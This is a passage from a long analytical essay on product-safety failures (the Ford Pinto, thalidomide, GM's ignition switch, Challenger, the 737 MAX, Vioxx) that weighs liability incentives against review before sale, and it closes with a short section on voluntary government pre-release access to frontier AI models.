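The second study is much better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the standard saved nobody. Only about 15 per cent of the cars that burned in fatal crashes had been hit from behind. About 1,020 people a year died in burning cars, so rear impacts probably accounted for around 150 of these deaths. If the standard had prevented a fifth of the rear-impact deaths, it would have saved about 30 people a year, but the total would have fallen by only 3 per cent. Parsons could easily have missed a change that small.

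The 14 per cent reduction in fires may also be an underestimate. Police reports include fires that started before the crash, which a stronger fuel tank cannot prevent. As many as half of the reported fires may have been of this kind. If half were, the standard cut fires caused by crashes by about 28 per cent. It may also have prevented some burns. In crashes with injuries, fires fell by 14 per cent in Ohio and 10 per cent in Michigan, but the Michigan result could have been due to chance.

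These uncertainties greatly affect whether the rule was worth its cost. On the 1983 figures, the rule cost the country $85 million a year, or about $213,000 for each death prevented. That is cheap, and close to the $200,000 that Ford's 1973 memo put on a life. If the rule instead cost $9.70 a car, on about ten million cars a year, and prevented 30 deaths a year, the cost would be more than $3 million for each death prevented. That is expensive by the standards of the time, though it leaves out the burns and the roughly 3,900 car fires prevented each year.

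The evaluations also show that Ford exaggerated the cost for cars. Its memo said that protection against rollover leaks alone would cost $11 per vehicle. The whole upgrade, covering rollovers and impacts from every side, cost $9.70 per car in 1988 money, or less than $4 in 1973 money. Ford's estimate was about right for light trucks.

In 2003 the regulator adopted a much harder rear-impact test, which carmakers had to phase in from September 2006. A barrier with a crushable face now hits one side of the car's rear at 50 miles per hour. This fixed the weakness Parsons had identified, that the old test was far gentler than most fatal crashes. By then few people were dying in rear-end fires, and the regulator expected the change to save at most a couple of dozen lives a year.

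### The ignition switch and recall law today

General Motors' slow response to a faulty ignition switch suggests that the Pinto cases did not teach carmakers to fix known dangers promptly. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and the power assistance for the steering and brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. Engineers knew in the early 2000s that the switch turned too easily. In 2005 the company rejected several remedies, partly because of their cost. It did not begin the recall, which grew to about 2.6 million cars, until February 2014. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the company's compensation fund, approved claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

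The regulator had missed the danger too. Its staff considered investigating in 2007 and again in 2010, and both times decided that the evidence was too weak, much as their predecessors had with the Pinto in 1974. A lawsuit exposed the fault when an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart old and new switches and found that General Motors had changed the design without changing the part number.

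This case shows that the threat of a lawsuit was not a reliable deterrent, even at a company that had watched Ford's disgrace. Lawsuits did better at uncovering the fault than at preventing it. But one bad case cannot show that deterrence failed in general, because nobody can count the faults that companies fixed for fear of being sued.

The penalties have risen since the 1970s. In 2014 General Motors paid the regulator $35 million, then the legal maximum and less than 1 per cent of its profit for the previous year. It paid another $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case, though prosecutors charged no individual. Congress raised the regulator's maximum to $105 million that year, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it above $130 million. In real terms, the current maximum is about thirty times the $800,000 limit that Ford cited in Grimshaw's case.

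A 2000 law, passed after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers, also requires makers to send the regulator regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that might reveal a defect. Once a maker decides that a safety defect exists, it must tell the regulator within five working days, and it must normally notify owners within 60 days and repair the cars free. Makers still certify their own cars in 2026.

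Under the stricter enforcement, Ford agreed in November 2024 to a penalty of up to $165 million, partly for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly. In 2025 it issued more than 100 recalls, a record for any carmaker. Its cars may have had more faults, or the company may have become quicker to admit them.

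## Did the pursuit of profit cause these failures?

Profit helped cause both failures, but it explains some decisions much better than others. The evidence for its role is strongest after the first warnings, when Grünenthal fought to keep Contergan on open sale and Ford put off protecting its fuel tanks. The evidence is weaker for the decisions to launch the products, and weakest for the vote against a recall by the Ford office that received reports of burned Pintos from 1973 on.

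### When a safety fix pays

Suppose a fix costs c per product. Without it, there is a probability p that the product will cause a loss worth L in money. The fix is worth making for society as a whole whenever

c < p × L

A company that cares only about profit compares the cost with what it expects to pay out itself. If q is the chance that someone makes it pay, it will fit the part only when

c < q × p × L

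For example, a $10 part might prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $20, so the part is worth fitting. But if the company expects to pay for the loss in only four cases out of ten, its expected cost is $8, and it saves $2 by leaving the part out. It will also leave out any other fix for this danger that costs between $8 and $20.

Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that a company that always pays for the harm it causes will choose the right amount of care. If it sometimes escapes liability, courts can restore the incentive by dividing the damages by q, the probability that the company is held liable. In the example, the company would pay $500,000 in each case it lost, and its expected bill would return to $20.

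The main economic argument for punitive damages is that they make up for the harm a wrongdoer would otherwise escape paying for. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the victim's loss divided by the share of such harm that the wrongdoer pays for. Richard Grimshaw received about $6 million in all for losses that the jury put at $2.5 million. By this formula, that was the right amount if Ford was paying for about 42 per cent of the harm from such fires. The jury's original $125 million would have been right only if Ford was paying for about 2 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, and the court also wanted to punish Ford, which is a separate aim. Punishing a company is hard because shareholders and customers often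 bear the cost instead of the employees responsible.

### Why companies escape paying

The most obvious reason is that victims may not know what hurt them. When a car burns after a collision, the family blames the other driver, and a mother who took one sleeping pill while pregnant may not remember it.

Even a victim who suspects the product has to prove that it caused the injury, and courts usually require this to be more likely than not. Suppose a drug raises the rate of a birth defect from three in 1,000 to five in 1,000. It causes two of every five cases among exposed children, but the chance that it caused any particular case is only 40 per cent, so the company pays nobody. Some courts have instead made companies pay in proportion to the probability, which here would mean 40 per cent of each affected child's loss. The usual rule was less of an obstacle for thalidomide's victims because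 their limb defects were otherwise so rare, but it would be a serious one for victims of a drug that made a common defect slightly more common.

Delay, settlements and bankruptcy mostly reduce how much a company pays, rather than the chance that it pays at all. A smaller payment affects its decision in the same way as a lower chance of paying, so q can also stand for the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

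Compensation costs a company less when it is delayed. Grimshaw waited almost six years for a verdict, and a company that earns 8 per cent a year on its money can cover a dollar due in six years by setting aside 63 cents today. Delay matters even more to individual managers, who may have left before the company has to pay. Grünenthal's Heinrich Mückter received a share of the money from each package as it sold, while the company did not agree to compensate the children until more than eight years after it withdrew the drug.

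A family that needs money urgently may settle for much less than its loss, and some British thalidomide families were under pressure to do so. If the terms are secret, other victims may never learn that they have a claim. Grünenthal's original $31 million comes to less than $12,000 for each of the 2,646 German victims registered by 2016, and the law that set up their foundation ended any further claims against the company.

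Finally, a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 million could cause $100 million of harm, the last $90 million gives it no reason to be careful. It also has little reason to insure itself fully, because its premiums would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. This was a bigger problem with a family firm like Grünenthal than with Ford, which was worth $7.7 billion.

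### Why buyers do not correct the problem

Buyers who understand a product's risks can push a company to make it safer, even without the threat of lawsuits. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected injuries. Informed customers would pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer would fit it.

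This fails when buyers cannot tell which maker's product is safer. Suppose they know how dangerous small cars are on average, but not which ones have a well-protected fuel tank. A company that adds a shield then has higher costs than its rivals and cannot charge more, so no company adds one. Shavell shows that even buyers who are right about the average risk then get too little safety. If they underestimate that risk, they also buy too many of the cars.

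Ford's managers doubted that customers would pay for safety. Dennis Gioia, who worked in the company's recall office in the 1970s, remembers a corporate belief that "safety doesn't sell", a remark attributed to Lee Iacocca. The belief came from an earlier, failed attempt to advertise safety (Gioia, 2013, *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, a reprint of a 1992 essay). Yet Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars, apparently because they did well in crash tests and had safety features that other makers did not offer. Buyers could check test results and features, but they could not see how a Pinto's fuel tank would behave in a crash.

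What the market for thalidomide lacked was information. A pregnant woman who knew what the pill could do would have refused it.

### The Pinto in numbers

By mid-1977, federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in about 2.4 million Pintos, or one for every 89,000 cars. At $200,000 a life, the expected loss was about $2.25 a car, just under the $2.35 cost of a shield for the tank and far below the $15.30 cost of the package of structural changes.

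The calculation leaves out injuries and any deaths after mid-1977, so it understates the benefit of the fixes. It is also based on the assumption that either fix would have prevented all 27 deaths, which overstates the benefit. In its 1973 memo on rollovers, Ford assumed one serious burn injury, valued at $67,000, for every death. Adding burn injuries alone at that rate raises the expected loss to $3.00 a car, which is more than the shield cost and so changes the result for the shield.

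The value placed on a life matters even more. The table goes back to counting deaths alone:

| Value of preventing a death | Expected loss per car | $2.35 shield worth fitting? | $15.30 package worth fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (the regulator's figure in 1972) | $2.25 | No, by 10 cents | No |
| $559,680 (the award to Lilly Gray's family) | $6.30 | Yes | No |
| $1.4 million (roughly $10 million today) | $15.75 | Yes | Yes, just |

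The shield breaks even if a life is valued at about $209,000, and the package breaks even at about $1.36 million. Both would have been worthwhile at the values American regulators use today.

Whether the shield would save Ford money depended on q, the share of the harm it expected to pay for. If it expected to pay for half, a loss of $3.00 a car would have cost it only $1.50, and it would have left the shield out. But juries could value a death far more highly than the regulator did. If every death had cost Ford as much as Lilly Gray's, the shield would have saved it money as long as Ford paid in more than about 37 per cent of cases. The two judgments from that crash came to about $6.6 million, more than the $5.6 million cost of putting a shield in every car.

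In hindsight, leaving out the shield was probably a bad decision even for a company that cared only about money. Ford's managers could not have predicted these awards in 1970. They may have expected to pay very little, or they may never have estimated what they would pay.

### Safety can be profitable too

Companies can lose a great deal of business when people believe that their products are dangerous, as examples in Polinsky and Shavell's 2010 article show. After seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its market share fell from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. It recovered to 24 per cent after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the United States in 1985 but fewer than 23,000 in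 1988, because of reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. In a later study, the government blamed the drivers, so Audi may have lost sales over a fault that its cars did not have.

The article argues that this pressure is strongest for products that sell widely, because journalists and regulators watch them closely, and that lawsuits therefore probably add little. Studies of several such products had found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability. The two sides together also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

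Thalidomide and the Pinto were both sold very widely, but they do not refute the claim that market pressure often works. That claim allows for exceptions when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. Thalidomide's birth defects were delayed and hard to trace, and fatal Pinto fires were rare, so the two cases show where market pressure is weak.

Concern for reputation can also make a company more secretive. It gives the company a good reason to test a product thoroughly before launch, but after launch it becomes a reason to hide any complaint that only the company knows about. Grünenthal sold Contergan as an unusually harmless drug, so when it falsely told a neurologist that it had heard of no nerve damage, it was protecting the reputation for safety that made the drug valuable.

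Fear of lawsuits can do the same. According to Gioia, Ford's legal office banned the word "failure", and it banned "problem" even from service bulletins because the word suggested that the company admitted fault. Employees had to write "condition" instead of "problem".

### Inside Ford's recall office

Gioia was an unlikely person to put profit before lives. He had protested against the Vietnam War and criticised business ethics in his management classes, and he joined Ford in 1972 hoping to change it from within. In the summer of 1973 he became its recall coordinator and took over about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety faults. One covered 12 heavy trucks whose wheels were likely to break, and another covered power-steering pumps on millions of cars.

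He also looked for new faults in field reports. A few described Pintos "lighting up" after apparently slow rear-end collisions. He treated a fault as serious if it happened often or had a cause he could trace directly, and the Pinto reports met neither condition. One report came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it with the others.

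Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected damaged vehicles. He was so revolted that he asked his department to consider a recall, although he still had little evidence on file. Everyone voted against it, including him. They did not yet know about the crash tests from before the launch.

When the test results reached the office, the group compared the Pinto with other small cars. They found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", with a tank that ruptured at speeds not much lower than those that ruptured its rivals' tanks, and again voted against a recall.

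Gioia, who became a professor of management, explains this with the psychological concept of a script, a learned routine for interpreting a familiar situation and responding to it. Scripts let a busy person handle hundreds of cases, but people following one tend to overlook whatever it leaves out. His script for recalls did not include ethical questions. He had also learned to suppress his feelings, because at first he woke at night wondering whether he had left someone in danger.

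Gioia wrote this long after the events, and he admits that it may seem self-serving. He relied partly on Mother Jones for what happened elsewhere in Ford, and he repeats the mistaken claim that the cost-benefit memo decided the Pinto's design. His account of his own office is much more reliable. The best evidence that he was sincere is that he owned a Pinto throughout this time and later sold it to his sister. He would hardly have done that if he had thought he was trading lives for money.

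His account also shows why the routine failed. Twenty-seven deaths by mid-1977 is about four a year nationwide. An office that waited for frequent reports was bound to miss a danger like this unless someone told its staff the cause, which was in crash-test results that other parts of Ford already had.

The second vote is harder to excuse. By then the group had evidence of a cause, but they asked whether the Pinto was much worse than its rivals instead of whether a repair would cost less than the harm it prevented. A cheap repair can be worth making even if every other small car is just as dangerous.

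The comparison with rivals makes sense for a company that wants to know whether a regulator or a court will single it out. Profit may therefore have shaped the routine even if nobody involved was thinking about it. Gioia says Ford could not recall every car with a potential problem "and stay in business". The oil crisis had also made small cars like the Pinto especially valuable to the company, though he does not remember this obviously influencing him.

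### The same drift without shareholders

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA, a public agency with no shareholders, came to approve the launch, and published her findings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

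Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided it was an acceptable risk and approved further flights. Because the shuttles kept coming back safely, damage that had once been alarming came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules.

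Her study shows that an organisation can drift into accepting a deadly fault even when it is not seeking a profit. But NASA did face financial pressure. It had promised frequent flights to justify its budget, and Morton Thiokol, the private company that supplied the boosters, wanted to keep its contract. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The danger would therefore remain without the profit motive, because deadlines and budgets can have much the same effect.

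The resemblance to Ford is closest in the recall office. The few Pinto reports looked so much like the hundreds of other accident reports Gioia had handled that he did not treat them as a special case. The resemblance is weaker for the original design. According to the California Court of Appeal, carmakers normally redesigned and retested when a prototype failed a fuel-system test. If so, engineers following the usual routine would have changed the Pinto.

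### Ignorance and weak regulators

In the model, a company that believes p is zero will spend nothing on safety, no matter how much it cares about its customers or how certain it is to pay for any harm. Grünenthal's defenders describe the company's position before November 1961 in roughly this way. Few drug companies tested for birth defects, and regulators did not ask them to.

But a company can choose whether to find out what p is. Suppose a study of pregnant animals costs 50,000 marks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise injure 5,000 children. On average it prevents five injuries, at 10,000 marks each. That would be well worth paying, but not for a company that expects to bear only a small part of the cost of those injuries. A low q therefore makes companies less likely both to look for dangers and to fix them. Shavell makes the related point that companies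 have less reason to inform themselves about dangers if courts excuse them for accidents nobody could have foreseen.

Weak regulation explains why a company faced so few obstacles to selling a dangerous product, though not why it would want to sell one. West German officials hesitated to require prescriptions for Contergan, and American officials took more than eight years to bring in a rear-impact rule. Grünenthal and Ford had each resisted those measures, so they were partly responsible for the weak regulation.

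### What evidence would distinguish greed from ignorance?

A greedy company and an ignorant one may sell the same dangerous product, but they should respond differently to a warning. The ignorant company has reason to investigate and tell its customers, while the greedy one will try to keep the warning quiet to protect its sales.

The Grünenthal employee who took thalidomide home to his pregnant wife can't have thought it dangerous, and Gioia can't have thought his own Pinto was either. But we can infer little from this about what the senior managers knew.

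The best evidence that the pursuit of profit caused these failures would be a document in which decision-makers weighed a known danger against the cost of removing it. The lack of such a document does not prove innocence, because companies have good reason not to write these things down. Shortly before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court issued a decision that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks and benefits. But the law professor Gary Schwartz, cited in *Polishing up the Pinto*, believed that many companies were reluctant to do this because jurors found it unconscionable.

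### Judging thalidomide

The evidence suggests that Grünenthal was negligent and ignorant of the danger when it launched thalidomide in 1957. Nobody has found a document showing that the company knew the drug could harm an embryo. Profit probably encouraged the company to test the drug so little and promote it so widely, but that is an inference from its situation.

The evidence that greed contributed to the nerve damage is very strong, because in a 1960 memo Mückter gave the value of over-the-counter sales as a reason to resist a prescription rule. Keeping the drug available without a prescription for profit also helped cause some of the birth defects, though the managers apparently did not know about them.

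During the last 12 days of sales, the company knew of the suspected link between thalidomide and birth defects, but it offered a warning label instead of stopping sales at once. It may have honestly doubted Widukind Lenz's evidence, which was still incomplete. But a new label would have cost it far less than withdrawal, and if Lenz was right, each extra day of sales could injure more children.

### Judging the Pinto

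Ford had more warning before launch than Grünenthal did, because prototypes built to stand in for the Pinto had leaked fuel in its crash tests. Harley Copp testified that managers kept the design to save money. This is believable because the limits on price and weight and the rushed schedule were all meant to help the Pinto compete with cheap imports. But the claim rests heavily on one witness who had fallen out with the company, and Ford's engineers also had technical doubts about the alternatives. The pursuit of profit very probably contributed to the launch design, but it is less certain that anyone knowingly accepted deaths to save a few dollars a car.

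The case against Ford is stronger for 1971. A standard Pinto had by then failed a crash test, yet exhibit 125 contains a recommendation to delay protection for the fuel tanks to save money. The exhibit is evidence that managers put off a known safety improvement for money, but not that they had estimated the number of victims.

Routine and missing information better explain the recall office's decisions, at least in the first vote. A record of what was said at the second meeting would help, especially if it showed whether anyone mentioned the cost of a recall. For the launch, the most useful discovery would be a dated record of what Iacocca and the other senior managers were told about the crash tests before August 1970, and the reason they gave for keeping the tank where it was.

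## Would review before sale have prevented either failure?

Under review before sale, a company must produce evidence before it can sell its product, and the reviewer does not have to decide whether the company is greedy or merely ignorant. We can check how well this worked for thalidomide because several countries dealt with the drug at about the same time under different rules. We have no such comparison for the Pinto, and whether review would have prevented that failure depends on what a reviewer could have asked for.

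### The same pill in five countries

| Country | Check before sale | On general sale | Injured children | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | No effective check | October 1957 to November 1961 | About 5,000 | 90 |
| Britain | None | 1958 to late 1961 | About 2,000 | 38 |
| Canada | Officials let it through | April 1961 to March 1962 | 115 | 6 |
| East Germany | Expert committee, reportedly refused | Never | 12 to 80 | 1 to 5 |
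| United States | Review, never approved | Never | 17 (official count) | 0.1 |

These counts are rough, and each country used a different method. *Thalidomid-Embryopathie 60 Jahre* (2022), a German medical review, puts the West German number at more than 5,000, while the American figure covers only cases the FDA confirmed. But the gaps are too wide for counting errors to explain. Even if the true American number were 400, the rate would be about a fortieth of West Germany's.

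West German companies faced almost no obstacle to selling a new medicine. Medicines "only had to be registered", according to *History*, an account by BfArM, Germany's present drug regulator. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm explain that officials expected a proper drug law throughout the 1950s and left weak interim rules in place until it arrived.

Canada makes the best comparison with the United States, because Merrell applied to both countries in the same month. It sent its data to the Canadian health department on 8 September 1960. On 10 November Frances Kelsey told the company that its American application was incomplete. Canada approved the drug twelve days later, according to The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today*, which takes its dates from Merrell's chronology. The Canadian procedure may have been closer to filing papers than to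 a full review, but officials had the 500-page submission for 75 days and did not stop the sale.

Canadian officials were also slow to act on bad news. Prescriptions began on 1 April 1961, and the drug came off the market on 2 March 1962, according to thalidomide.ca's *I Wish to Be Recognized as a Thalidomide Survivor*. Officials had known of the suspected birth defects since 1 December, so three of the eleven months of sales came after the warning. If women had taken thalidomide at a steady rate, those months would account for about a quarter of the total exposure, though the news must have deterred some doctors from prescribing it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* reports that some pharmacies still had the drug after March.

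The health minister, J. Waldo Monteith, defended the delay by calling the early reports "sketchy". C. A. Morrell, who ran the Food and Drug Directorate, told a doctor who wanted thalidomide back that it might return if the medical profession took a stand. The official toll of 115 may be much too low. Campaigners whose book is discussed in The Conversation think more than 400 babies could have been injured, many of whom died early.

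East Germany never sold thalidomide, and German accounts credit the country's central committee of drug experts with rejecting it. The committee had official standing from 1949, according to iCHSTM (2013), the programme of a congress on the history of science. Faulhaber (2015), a former member, recalls in *Friedrich Jung* that it decided on new drugs and trials purely on scientific grounds, never economic ones.

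That does not establish why the committee refused thalidomide. Faulhaber's account is a fond memoir of the committee's chairman. He began working with the committee only in the 1970s and does not discuss thalidomide. He does say that the committee kept the range of medicines small, so it may have refused the drug because it saw no need for another sedative, without suspecting any danger. Some East German women took thalidomide anyway, because people brought it over from West Germany.

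### What the comparison can prove

Keeping thalidomide off the market undoubtedly spared children. According to O&G Magazine's *Making headlines*, West German cases fell sharply after July and August 1962, eight to nine months after the withdrawal, and the end of the epidemic followed the date of withdrawal in other countries too.

If the FDA had approved thalidomide, the United States would have had about 16,000 injured children at West Germany's rate per head, or about 1,200 at Canada's. The Canadian figure is probably the better guide, because Merrell would have sold the drug in the United States for only about a year before the news arrived from Germany.

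It is much harder to show that a country with a review system would have refused the drug. Of the three countries in the table where officials examined it, two kept it out. If we treat these as three independent trials, the chance of refusal could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. But they were not independent, because the countries differed in politics, trade and medical habits as well as in drug law.

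Prescription rules may also explain part of the difference. Austria sold thalidomide only on prescription and had relatively few injured children. Sweden did the same and had more than 100, or at least 13 per million people, which is far below the West German rate. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm note that newspapers of the time took the drug's absence from the United States, France and the eastern bloc as proof that the disaster was avoidable. They think people have sometimes overstated the role of state regulation and overlooked chance.

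Kelsey's delay worked only because America could learn from other countries' victims. If every country had held thalidomide back for fourteen months and asked only for better paperwork, nobody would have learned about the birth defects in that time, and the epidemic would have started fourteen months later.

If a West German reviewer like Kelsey had received Grünenthal's application in 1957, she could have objected to the weak trials, as Kelsey did. But doctors had not yet published the reports of nerve damage that led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Grünenthal could have run a more careful trial of Contergan as a sleeping pill and passed the review.

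Such a reviewer would also have depended on what the company chose to hand over. *The Thalidomide Catastrophe* alleges that the American company Smith, Kline & French declined to license the drug partly because two women in its trial gave birth to deformed babies. If so, requiring companies to disclose every earlier trial might have exposed the danger before most of the victims were conceived. But the book was written by campaigners, and other accounts say that Smith, Kline & French dropped thalidomide because it worked poorly.

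A review in 1957 would have reliably stopped thalidomide only if it had required tests on pregnant animals of a suitable species, such as rabbits. Few people were asking for such tests at the time. Without that requirement, approval might have depended on how strict the reviewer was. The United States stopped the drug, while Canada's more lenient review let it through.

West Germany might have gained as much from a public office that collected reports of side effects as from review before sale. The historian Anne Crumbach argues in Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm's book that Grünenthal could control what others knew because doctors and pharmacists who noticed harm usually told only the manufacturer. A public office that received the same reports would have seen cases of nerve damage accumulating by 1960 and could have warned doctors.

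### What would a reviewer have done with the Pinto?

An official who checked the Pinto against the existing rules in the summer of 1970 would have approved it, because Standard 301 did not yet cover rear impacts.

An official with the power to demand other tests would have had good reason to ask for a rear-crash test, since the regulator had proposed one in 1969. The Pinto would quite likely have failed, because two of Ford's modified Capris had leaked in a similar test.

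Ford's response is less certain. The company already had its tooling by then and would have fought any demand to move the tank. It would more likely have offered parts it could add without changing the body, such as a shield and a better filler pipe. Those would have helped mainly in slower collisions.

The reviewer might also have compared the Pinto with other small cars, as Ford's recall office later did, and been reassured. An official who had just approved the Chevrolet Vega would have found it awkward to refuse the Pinto.

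A duty to hand over internal test results would probably have achieved more than an official inspection. If the law had required Ford to send the regulator its 1969 crash test records before launch, officials would have known what to ask. Such a duty can still fail if a company forges its results, as Merrell did with its monkey chart.

Review would probably have made the Pinto somewhat safer, provided the reviewer could go beyond the published standards. The possible gain was much smaller than with thalidomide, because the Pinto's fuel tank hurt far fewer people.

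### How Europe approves cars

European countries require approval before a new car goes on sale. The maker submits a model, or "type", to a national authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, often a private testing company that the maker pays, carries out or witnesses the tests. If the type passes, the authority approves it, and the maker certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. A 1970 directive began to merge the national systems, and an approval from one member state is now valid throughout the European Union.

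European approval before sale would not necessarily have caught the Pinto's fuel tank problem either, because the authority tests a car against written requirements. The United Nations rules on fire risk, which European approval draws on, long made the rear crash test optional for manufacturers. European carmakers of the 1960s often put the tank above the axle in small cars, though no rear crash test required them to.

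A company can cheat an approval test, as Volkswagen was found to have done in 2015. It had fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. The cars had passed in Europe and in the United States, which lets carmakers certify safety themselves but requires government approval for emissions. Researchers found the fraud by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The European Commission has since gained the power to test cars already on sale and to fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

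Road death rates don't show which system is better. In 2023 the European Union had about 46 road deaths per million people and the United States about 122, but Americans drive much further and in larger vehicles. Whether cars are approved before sale probably explains little of that gap.

### Two products that passed review

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new automatic system pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the plane in 2017 but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as American law allows. An early safety assessment listed the system's limit as 0.6 degrees of movement in the tail surface, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing's simulator tests did not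 reproduce the several alarms that a broken sensor set off at once. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate.

The FDA reviewed the painkiller Vioxx under the much stricter drug law that followed thalidomide. It approved the drug in May 1999 after trials in about 5,000 people, and some 20 million Americans took it. In 2000 a trial of 8,000 patients found four or five times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. Its maker, Merck, argued that the older drug must be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo. David Graham,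 an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Boeing could have found the fault before launch with a realistic simulation, so a more independent reviewer might have prevented the crashes. With Vioxx, the trials before approval were too small. Suppose one patient in 200 has a heart attack each year anyway, and a drug doubles this rate. In a year-long trial with 500 patients in each group, we would expect five heart attacks with the drug and two or three without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each group, we would expect 50 and 25, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

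### When review is worth most

Review before sale is worth having when

p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the product has a hidden danger, d is the chance that the review finds it, and H is the harm the product would otherwise do before someone stopped it. C is the cost of the review, including whatever people lose by waiting. All four products did serious harm, but they differ greatly in how easily a test could have revealed it:

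| Product | Harm after launch | Test that could have shown the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About 5,000 injured children in West Germany | A study of pregnant rabbits |
| Ford Pinto | 27 deaths by mid-1977, plus burns | A rear crash test |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | A realistic simulation of a failed sensor |
| Vioxx | 88,000 to 140,000 cases of heart disease (estimate) | A trial of many thousands of patients |

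H is large when harm takes a long time to appear. Thalidomide injured children about eight months before their birth. Even if a doctor had identified the cause on the day the first injured baby was born, another eight months of pregnancies would already have been at risk. If a fault appears on the first day, as a stuck accelerator would, the maker can act while few people own the product.

Review before sale is also more valuable when the harm can't be undone. If a phone's battery wears out too quickly, the company can replace it, so little is lost by finding out after sale. But a recall can't restore a child's arms. Approving a product that can do such harm and correcting it later means accepting that people will be injured before anyone learns of the danger.

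Review matters even more when people cannot trace the harm to the product. Thalidomide's injuries were unusual enough for doctors to notice an epidemic. Someone who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx looked like any other heart patient, so neither doctors nor courts could easily connect the heart attack to the drug. Investigators of a plane crash usually have flight recorders and can often find the cause within weeks, so monitoring should have worked better for the 737 MAX than for either drug. It failed because officials saw the risk and waited to act.

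None of this helps if d is close to zero. Reviewers who don't know what to test for add delay and little safety, and they may give buyers false confidence. Thalidomide is the clearest case for review because its harm was delayed, permanent and hard to trace, and a fairly cheap animal study could have revealed it. Vioxx had most of the same features, but revealing its harm required a large, long trial. A sensible regulator might have approved Vioxx for patients who had few alternatives and required the trial to start at once.

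### The cases nobody hears about

Thalidomide and the Pinto became famous because reporters could photograph the victims. People harmed by delay leave no such record, so we can learn about H from famous disasters but almost nothing about C.

Cars show how easily C can go unnoticed. Suppose that a review holds up new models for six months, so that a million people buy an older design instead. Suppose also that the older design is just 1 per cent more dangerous. Small cars of the 1970s had about 300 deaths a year per million cars. Over ten years, about 30 more people would die:

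1,000,000 cars × 300 deaths per million × 1% × 10 years = 30 deaths

Those 30 deaths are slightly more than the 27 that made the Pinto notorious, and nobody could name any of the victims. If the older design were only 0.1 per cent more dangerous, the delay would cause three deaths and the review might well be worth it. A burned-out Pinto would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to choose between them.

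The successes of review are hard to see for the same reason. When a reviewer keeps a dangerous product off the market everywhere, nobody is hurt, so nobody writes a book about it. Kelsey became a national hero because other countries had sold thalidomide and Americans could see the harm she had spared them. If every regulator had refused the drug in 1957, it would now be forgotten, and its makers might still object to the delay.

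The 737 MAX and Vioxx are no more representative than thalidomide and the Pinto. Critics of regulators choose them because people died, while the thousands of aircraft parts and medicines that passed review and worked as intended get little attention. To find out whether review does more good than harm, researchers have to count ordinary products too, including those that companies abandoned, as the studies of American drug law after 1962 tried to do.

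## What checks does an AI model face before and after release?

In December 2026 a company could release a new general-purpose AI model in the United States or the European Union without official approval. These models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nearly all the existing checks date from 2025 or 2026, and most apply only to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

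### Early access for the government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show them "covered frontier models" before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for giving dangerous medical advice.

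If a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. It also said the 30 days run until any wider release, but under the order's wording the period ends when the partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait.

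Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Frances Kelsey's objections kept thalidomide off the American market, whereas an AI developer can skip the review, or release its model even if the government's testers object.

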